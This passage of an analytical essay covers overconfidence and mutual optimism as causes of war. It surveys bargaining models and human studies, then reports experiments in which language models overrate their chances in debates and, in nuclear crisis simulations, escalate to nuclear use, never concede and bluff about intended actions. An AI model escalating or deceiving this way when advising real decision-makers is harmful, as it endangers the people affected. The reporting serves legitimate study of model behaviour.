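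Suppose Alice and Bob would each play only with a 4, 5 or 6, the rolls most likely to win. If Bob agrees to play, Alice can infer that he has at least a 4. Her own 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should refuse to play with it. Bob should refuse with a 4 for the same reason. A 5 can then only tie or lose, so both should refuse with that too, and a 6 can only tie with another 6. Since a tie still costs the fee, neither should ever play.

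Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. They assume that war happens only if both states choose it, that either can have a negotiated settlement instead, and that both know when war is about to begin. The states also have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Consider all the situations in which they would fight. Averaged over these situations, A's chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting, or A would have settled. The same is true of B. Adding the two conditions gives

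1 ≥ 1 + *cA* + *cB*

The left side is 1 because one of the two states must win, and the settlement shares on the right also add up to 1. The condition cannot hold if war costs anything, so rational states never fight under these assumptions.

The proof also covers some irrational leaders. A leader who ignores bad news, or fails to notice that an expected warning never came, will still avoid war if she always considers the true situation possible and her errors fit a certain nested pattern. An overprecise leader instead notices the news but gives it too much weight.

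### The dispute over who can stop a war

Slantchev and Tarar reject the assumption that either state can have a settlement whenever it wants one, because it would let one state impose peace on another that strictly prefers war. They call one result "obviously substantively silly". If a state content with the status quo could always reopen negotiations on the eve of an attack, it would keep making unacceptable offers, its dissatisfied rival could never fight, and nothing would change.

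In their own model, one state makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose that A makes the offer and does not know whether B is strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. Each would lose 0.15 by fighting. A strong B will accept no less than 0.60 of the prize, while a weak B will accept 0.10. A can guarantee peace by offering 0.60, but it gives away far too much if B is weak. It does better by offering 0.10 unless it thinks that the chance of B being strong is above

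(0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 62.5%

War therefore occurs when A is confident enough to make the low offer and B is strong enough to reject it. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism and conclude that it is necessary and sufficient for war in the model. A rejection shows A that B is strong, so A might then want to raise its offer. But if B could have any of three levels of strength, A may still be confident enough after one rejection to make another offer that the strongest B would refuse.

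In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) reply that this conclusion is nearly true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call A "optimistic" exactly when it is willing to make a risky offer. They also object that B knows its true chance of winning, so it cannot be optimistic in the usual sense. Once A is past the threshold, further optimism makes war less likely. A's low offer leads to war 60% of the time if A correctly thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong, but only 10% of the time if A correctly puts that chance at 10%.

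That last objection applies to accurate beliefs, but overconfidence can change what A offers. Suppose that B is strong in 70% of crises like this one. An accurate A will offer 0.60 and always avoid war. If A underrates B and puts the chance at 50%, it will offer 0.10 and fight in 70% of these crises. Overprecision could instead prevent war. If the evidence supports only a 55% chance that B is strong, an accurate A will offer 0.10 and risk war, but an overprecise A that puts the chance at 80% will offer 0.60.

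Wars can also begin when a bargaining range exists and neither side is optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, study crises in which either state can attack. In one example, two thirds of armies are sound and one third have a hidden weakness. A sound army beats a weak one 65% of the time, and all other contests are even. War costs 0.10, and peace gives each side half the prize.

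On average, a sound army has a 55% chance of winning, which makes war worth 0.45 to it, less than the 0.50 it gets from peace. But suppose it expects every other sound army to attack. Its decision then matters only if its rival does not attack, which means the rival is weak. Attacking a weak army is worth 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so it attacks too. The example also has an outcome in which nobody attacks, and which of the two occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Mutual pessimism therefore makes a settlement possible but does not guarantee peace.

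Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends the mutual optimism account without assuming that leaders are irrational. A state with high resolve, meaning that it cares deeply about the issue, may choose to fight even if it expects to lose. Its rival cannot tell whether the state is willing to fight because of good intelligence or high resolve, so the rival has less reason to become pessimistic. Debs argues that Russian officials in 1914 lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because of their high resolve, while German leaders welcomed Russia's mobilization as a justification for their own plans.

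### How overprecision weakens the inference

In the dice game, Alice lowers her estimate because she assumes that Bob's information is as good as hers. An overprecise government may not make that assumption. Suppose that A and B, with their favourable signals of 0.5, each learn exactly what signal the other received. Each should now average its prior belief in equal strength, its own signal and its rival's signal, weighting each by one divided by its variance. The result depends on how accurate each side thinks the two signals are.

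| Believed error variance: own signal, rival's signal | Estimate before learning rival's signal | Estimate after | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (accurate) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25, 1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 0.25, unlimited (rival's signal is worthless) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.63 |

Learning a rival's signal completely corrects a government's estimate if the government is too sure of all intelligence, including the rival's, but not if it is too sure of only its own. In the third row, each side gives its own signal four times as much weight as its rival's, and they remain too far apart to settle even though they now have the same evidence. Real governments would probably learn less than this, since they usually see only that a rival is willing to fight and have to guess why.

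Slantchev and Tarar describe the extreme case in the last row, which they consider outside a rationalist theory. A leader who is sure that he is stronger, and that his rival cannot see it, learns nothing from her willingness to fight. If she is just as sure that she is stronger and that he cannot see it, both will be eager to prove their strength by fighting.

The kind of overprecision that remains after this inference includes a kind of overplacement, because each government ranks its own intelligence above its rival's when the two are equally good. Interval tests do not measure this overplacement, because they do not show how much weight people or language models would give to someone else's conflicting estimate. The closest evidence on language models is Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that the models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

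### Models with differing priors

Fey and Ramsay's proof depends on the common prior. If the two states start from different beliefs, they weight the same possible wars differently when averaging their chances of winning, and the two averages can add up to more than 1. Each state can then expect to win even though it knows the other is willing to fight.

Smith and Stam (2006) defend their 2004 model, which assumes that two nations disagree from the start about who would eventually win. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that this kind of explanation is close to a tautology. Saying that nations fight because they have different priors is like saying that they fight because they like fighting, unless something explains where the priors come from.

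They also show that people with a common prior can draw different conclusions from the same news. Suppose that there are six equally likely possibilities, numbered 1 to 6, and that A would win a war only in the first two. The truth is number 2. A's private information has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and B's has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one in three chance. Then both learn that number 3 is false. A's estimate stays the same, but B now gives A a chance of one half. (In this case the result is mutual pessimism, since each side thinks more highly of the other's chances than the other does.)

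Overprecision offers an answer to the charge of tautology. Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that a model in which states share a prior but process information badly can always be rewritten as one in which they are rational but have different priors. Experiments such as Moore and Healy's can measure how badly people process information, so the assumption that leaders weigh evidence badly does not have to be inferred from the wars it is meant to explain.

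Overplacement can also enter a model as a prior, and the result depends on whether evidence can change the prior. Suppose A and B each start out believing the gap is 0.6 in their own favour. A neutral signal halves this to 0.3, which produces the overplaced estimates of 0.66 in the first table. If each then learns that the other's signal was also neutral, the gap shrinks to 0.2. Their estimates fall to 0.64 each, for a sum of 1.27, and they can settle. But if each side keeps adding 0.3 whatever the evidence shows, learning the second signal raises their estimates to 0.70 each, for a sum of 1.40, because they become more certain while staying just as biased.

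### Why overplacement might persist

Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The evolution of overconfidence*, use a model of contests to explain why a bias that leads to damaging wars might survive, even though states or people who misjudge their rivals might be expected to lose out to those who do not. Two individuals want a resource worth *r*. Each adds a bias, *k*, to its own strength and compares the total with a rough estimate of its rival's strength. It claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger. If only one claims the resource, it gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource.

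An individual with a positive *k* enters some fights that it loses, but it also gains resources from stronger rivals that wrongly back down. An unbiased individual gives up some of those resources. In an earlier version of the article, *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), overconfidence is the only stable outcome when the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting. That threshold falls to about 0.7 times the cost if errors in judging the rival follow a bell curve. Underconfidence does better when the resource is worth little. The bias grows as individuals become less certain about their rivals.

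Johnson and Fowler's "overconfidence" is overplacement, because their model adds *k* to an individual's own strength and not to its rival's. In the crisis between A and B, the prize is worth almost seven times the cost of fighting, well above either ratio. But the individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model cannot bargain to divide a resource, as A and B can, and a resource that neither claims goes to waste. This makes boldness more valuable to them than to a state that could get half the prize by negotiating.

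*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) extends the model to contestants that can also exaggerate their strength to others. It finds that individuals with high real ability may be both overconfident and prone to bluffing. A rival who suspects a bluff will learn less from a show of willingness to fight, which is the problem Fearon described.

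Language models did not evolve through contests like these, so the argument gives no direct reason to expect overplacement from them. Preference training does reward confident wording, but it does so when readers approve of an answer, not when a rival backs down.

### Contests that look easy and contests that look hard

Armies may make the same placement errors as Moore and Healy's students, who ranked themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. Suppose A and B each adopt a new type of drone and their exercises go much better than expected. This is because the drone is easy to use, but each army attributes part of its success to its own skill and assumes its rival is doing less well. If this leaves each side with a bias of 0.3 in its own favour, their estimates will add up to 1.33 and they will be unable to settle.

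If the drone is harder to use than expected, each army will blame itself for some of the trouble and assume that its rival is coping better. With a bias of 0.3 against itself, each army estimates its own chance of winning at 0.34, and the two estimates sum to 0.67. Mutual optimism should therefore be more likely when a contest looks easy to both sides, while both should be cautious when it looks hard.

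The students' errors about their own scores went in the opposite direction from their placement errors, and in a war they would affect the expected cost. An army that finds its task easy should slightly underestimate its own performance, and may therefore expect a war to cost more than it would. If each side put its cost at 0.20 instead of 0.15, the threshold would rise to 1.40 and a settlement would be possible despite the overplacement. On hard tasks, armies should overestimate their performance and expect war to cost less than it would. This error alone cannot remove the bargaining range, because the threshold never falls below 1 and the two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to only 0.67.

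The decision to fight depends on how hard the contest looks beforehand, and exercises against a pretend enemy may go smoothly before a war that proves very hard. Overprecision does not reverse as difficulty increases, so a government facing a hard contest may be cautious and still far too sure of its estimate.

A language model advising either army might not follow this pattern, which depends on knowing more about one's own side than about the rival.

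## Evidence from human and simulated conflicts

The formal models show how an error about relative strength can prevent a settlement, but not how often this happens. Estimating how often would require knowing each side's estimate of its chances, its true chances, and whether it chose to fight. Historians can usually establish only the last of these. Experimenters could in principle collect all three, but most have collected one or two.

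### War games with human players

In Dominic Johnson's *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), volunteers using networked computers played political leaders in a dispute. They ranked themselves against the other players before choosing whether to attack. According to the summary in *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), men, but not women, were overconfident about their chance of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

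A player who ranks himself above people who then beat him has overplaced himself, so overplacement was associated with fighting in this game, but it may not have caused it. The researchers did not raise or lower anyone's self-ranking, and people who enjoy attacking may also think highly of themselves. If men attacked more often for reasons unrelated to their self-rankings, the difference between the sexes could produce the association by itself. Johnson and colleagues add that players may have attacked to win a game rather than because they thought it was the best policy.

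*Dead Certain* reports a 2007 experiment in which 130 men, mostly students at the University of California at Santa Barbara, read about three invented crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. Acting as the American president, each man chose to concede, negotiate or attack. He then rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. The men attacked in 34% of cases, and their ratings averaged 6.3.

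Men who chose more aggressive policies were more confident in them (Kendall's tau = 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was about as strong within the Taliban and coup crises, but only 0.07 in the hijacking crisis.

As Johnson and colleagues point out, this measures confidence, not overconfidence, because nobody can know whether an invented policy would have worked. The correlation could also arise without any error. Suppose people with accurate beliefs will attack only if they see at least a 60% chance of success, because attacks use up lives and money, but will negotiate with a 40% chance. Those who attack will tend to be more confident than those who negotiate, though nobody will be overconfident. Johnson and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because Republicans were usually more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same policy. But none of those differences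 was statistically significant, and party could affect confidence even if the expected losses do too.

Party also accounts for some of the correlation. Republicans were more confident and more aggressive than Democrats, and within each party the correlation nearly disappeared (0.04 and 0.05). Among independents, the correlation was 0.33. Confidence still predicted aggression after the researchers adjusted for how liberal or conservative each man was, so the link is probably real but modest.

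### How well security officials judge uncertainty

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that officials have not learned to judge uncertainty better than students, which removes one reason to doubt that studies of students apply to governments. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners took Friedman's surveys while studying at four defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgments of the probability that a statement was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

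Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Sixty-eight percent of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Members of the public who took one of the surveys were about equally overconfident.

The survey measured confidence on individual items, so it does not separate overestimation from overprecision. The officials did not rank themselves against anyone or choose whether to fight.

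One of Friedman's experiments bears directly on mutual optimism. He gave half of a group of officials a statement such as "Boko Haram has killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010", and the other half the same statement with the names reversed. The average probabilities they assigned to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244. The officials had nothing to gain from either answer, so self-flattery is an unlikely cause. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false.

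A government planning a war is likely to ask its staff for the probability that its own offensive will succeed, and its rival will ask about its own chances. If the two armies are equal, the bias Friedman found could lead each staff to answer "55%". This would be mutual optimism without any overplacement or misleading intelligence. It would be mild, because the two estimates would sum to 110%, and the two states in the previous section's example could still settle at sums of up to 130%.

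Officials randomly assigned to read for two minutes about earlier officials' overconfidence gave more accurate answers than the others. Their answers were also closer to 50%, at an average distance of 23 percentage points compared with 28. If overprecision leads to wars, it may therefore be one of the easier causes to reduce, although Friedman did not test whether the improvement lasted.

Quick answers to a survey may also be worse than the advice that leaders receive. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He suggests that their organizations may check overconfidence and even overcorrect for it. But leaders don't always wait for careful analysis. Friedman argues that the Bush administration invaded Iraq on an intuitive assumption that the country would be easy to stabilize.

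### Secret allies, naval battles and July 1914

Nobody can survey the leaders of past wars, so researchers test mutual optimism by looking for historical situations in which rivals probably disagreed about their strength. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) used secret alliances. Suppose two states each have a strength of 10 and a secret ally with a strength of 5, and a state's chance of winning equals its side's share of the total strength. Each state counts its own ally but not its rival's, so each puts its chance at 15/25, or 60%, and the two estimates add up to 120%.

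Bas and Schub estimated such chances from an index of national capabilities and records of alliances, then compared them with a database of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to wars. According to the *Chicago Policy Review*'s summary of their study (2017), mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%, after adjusting for the states' relative power, distance, type of government and existing alliances. Raising the sum of the two estimated chances from 0.8 to 1.3 increased it from 2.6% to 3.1%. (The sum can fall below 1 because each state allows for secret allies that its rival might have.)

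The second increase is small for such a large change in beliefs. One reason may be that, under the settlement condition, only the part of the rise above 1 could rule out a deal. Bas and Schub may also have missed some mutual optimism, because their data omit alliances that are still secret.

Their test supports the mutual optimism account without showing that biased leaders cause wars. In the example, Moore and Healy's formula gives each state an overplacement of (15 − 10) − (15 − 15) = 5, but neither state has reasoned badly. Each lacks a fact that its rival has hidden. Bas and Schub illustrate this with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, in which Serbia hoped for Russian support and did not know that Germany had secretly committed itself to Austria-Hungary. (The summary describes Serbia as starting a war, but the crisis ended without one.)

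David Lindsey's test uses naval battles in the age of sail, when an admiral could often avoid a fight by sailing away. Suppose a fleet has 20 fewer guns than its enemy. If its admiral can leave, he should fight only if he knows of an advantage that makes up for the guns, such as a better-trained crew. Fleets that both choose to fight should therefore be more evenly matched than they look, and the number of guns should not predict the winner. If only one fleet can leave, the other has to fight whether or not it has a hidden advantage, so the number of guns should predict the winner.

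Marginal Revolution's post quoting Lindsey's abstract is titled *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), which summarizes the verdict fairly well. The test has some power to detect overplacement, although it does not measure any admiral's beliefs. If every admiral had behaved as though his fleet had 50 extra guns, outgunned fleets would often have stayed to fight and lost, and the number of guns would have predicted the winner of battles that both sides chose. The test could easily miss a slight bias. Overprecision is even harder to detect this way, because an admiral who trusts his crew's training too much still has a real reason to stay.

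The evidence from July 1914 is what leaders said and wrote. Debs notes that when Russia ordered general mobilization, which was certain to trigger a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. He argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory, even though the celebrations look like mutual optimism. A leader's enthusiasm for war is therefore weak evidence of any form of overconfidence.

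### Debates that both sides expect to win

Language models can be asked to state probabilities, which historical records lack. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models from 2024 and 2025, including o3-mini, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning in private. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself.

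| Opponent and conditions | Average claim after opening speech | Average claim after final speech | Debates in which both sides ended with high claims (about 75% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with claims visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

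A debate has one winner, so the two sides' true chances add up to 100%. If both claim 75%, they have together overstated their chances by 50 points. At least one side must be wrong, but we can't tell which from this alone, since one might really have a 75% chance and the other 25%.

The claims also do not show what kind of error it is. Suppose judges award points, each model expects to win by some margin, and its uncertainty about that margin follows a bell curve. The next table gives two ways a model could come to claim an 84% chance of winning, which is close to the average claim after the final speech.

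| Belief | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 1 point | 5 points | 58% |
| Overplaced | 5 points | 5 points | 84% |
| Overprecise | 1 point | 1 point | 84% |

A side that exaggerates its lead and a side that is too sure of a slight lead give the same answer to "Will you win?" Confidence ratings on individual test items have the same problem. Asking each side for its expected margin of victory and a 90% range for that margin would separate the two errors.

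Overprecision exaggerates bad signs as much as good ones, so by itself it should have left the copies' average at 50%. Something else must have pushed the claims upwards. Even the models that were told they had a 50% chance, and began at 50%, rose to 57%. Becoming surer that the sides were equal would have left them at 50%, so they must have come to favour their own side during the debate, which looks more like overplacement.

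However, overprecision could also have raised the average. Each model stated its chance of winning after writing its latest speech but before seeing its rival's speech from the same round. If its own speech looked strong and it did not allow for the fact that its rival's would probably look strong too, it could have put too much weight on evidence that always favoured it. Asking again once both final speeches were available would give the two sides the same evidence.

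A follow-up test raises doubts about whether the claims are estimates of relative strength. When the researchers told models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, the average opening claim was 63.9%, almost the same as for an opponent described as equally capable. A model that was comparing itself with its opponent should have lowered its claim. The models may instead have started from a habitual figure, as GPT-4o seemed to on the questions about Wikidata facts. The description did have some effect later, when confidence rose by 6.7 points over the debate instead of 11.

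Not every model was overconfident when debating a copy of itself. After the opening speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash put its chance of winning at 43% on average, compared with 55% for DeepSeek's chat model, 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70% for o3-mini. College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance on average, about the same as the models facing copies, but the debaters' answers varied much more.

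Models' confidence rose less when they were asked to consider why their opponent might win, increasing only from 67% to 70%. This fits Moore's account of overprecision.

The copies' opening claims added up to 128%, just below the 130% limit in the previous section's crisis, and the sum rose to 150% by the final speech. But the debaters could not settle or withdraw, so the experiment does not show whether the more confident models would have been more willing to fight. They also had nothing to lose, because no money changed hands even though the prompt described their claims as bets in dollars.

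Some of the confidence may be role-play, since debaters are expected to sound sure. When different models debated and a model's private reasoning contained a numerical estimate, that estimate disagreed with its stated chance only 9% of the time. The figure was 20% when copies could see each other's claims. Deliberate bluffing therefore explains little of the result, but a model playing a confident debater might stay in that role in its private reasoning too.

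The debates do not establish which models were most wrong, because the AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts on the same debate. They also chose the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A model that accounted for this pattern could reasonably have claimed a 70% chance of winning when it opposed the motion, but it should then have claimed 30% when it supported it. Debates between copies of the same model do not require a judge, because the two sides' chances of winning average 50%. However, copies tend to make the same mistakes, so 60 such debates are evidence about the habits of ten models rather than 60 independent tests.

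### Nuclear crises played by models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, play the leaders of two nuclear powers choosing whether to escalate a crisis. They played 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its rival's next move and stated its confidence in the forecast. It then announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

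These forecasts concern what the rival will do next, not who will win. Payne uses "optimism bias" to mean expecting a rival to be more restrained than it turns out to be. This is an error about the rival's intentions, not one of the three forms of overconfidence. It could still contribute to a war, because a leader who expects the other side to back down will also expect an easy victory.

The table compares each model's average forecast error with how often it escalated.

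| Model | Average forecast of rival's action | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it made strategic nuclear threats or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43 points too low | 64% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 points too high | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 points too high | 79% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that overestimated its rivals' restraint on average, and it used nuclear weapons in the fewest games. Claude's forecasts were nearly unbiased, and it escalated the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results do not suggest that optimism about a rival's restraint leads to escalation.

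In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept expecting its opponents to show restraint, and showed restraint itself. It lost all four such games against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it escalated as the deadline approached, and its median peak escalation was 900 points, up from 175 without one. Payne attributes this to the prospect of certain defeat. If so, GPT-5.2 took its greatest risks because it expected to lose, which is closer to Debs's description of Russia in 1914 than to mutual optimism.

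In some of these games, the other side was overconfident. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini was leading on what proved to be the last turn, and forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game turned into strategic nuclear war.

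Awareness of the risk of overconfidence did not reliably prevent it. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that its analytical approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics" and escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

Less optimistic forecasts would probably not have been enough to bring peace in Payne's games, because the players, unlike the states in the bargaining models, would not give anything up to avoid a war. The game offered eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no language model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any of them took was a return to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

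The game may have encouraged this. Every match ended with a winner, and a nuclear exchange had no consequences for the models outside the simulation. The instructions also assigned them roles and described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. When Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool", it may have been acting out the description of its leader rather than showing how it would advise a real government.

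When two copies of the same model play each other, the outcome can depend heavily on the disposition they share. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played its copy only once, and the scenarios differed, so the contrast is suggestive at best. But if two governments relied on the same model, they could share its caution or aggression as well as its errors about who would win.
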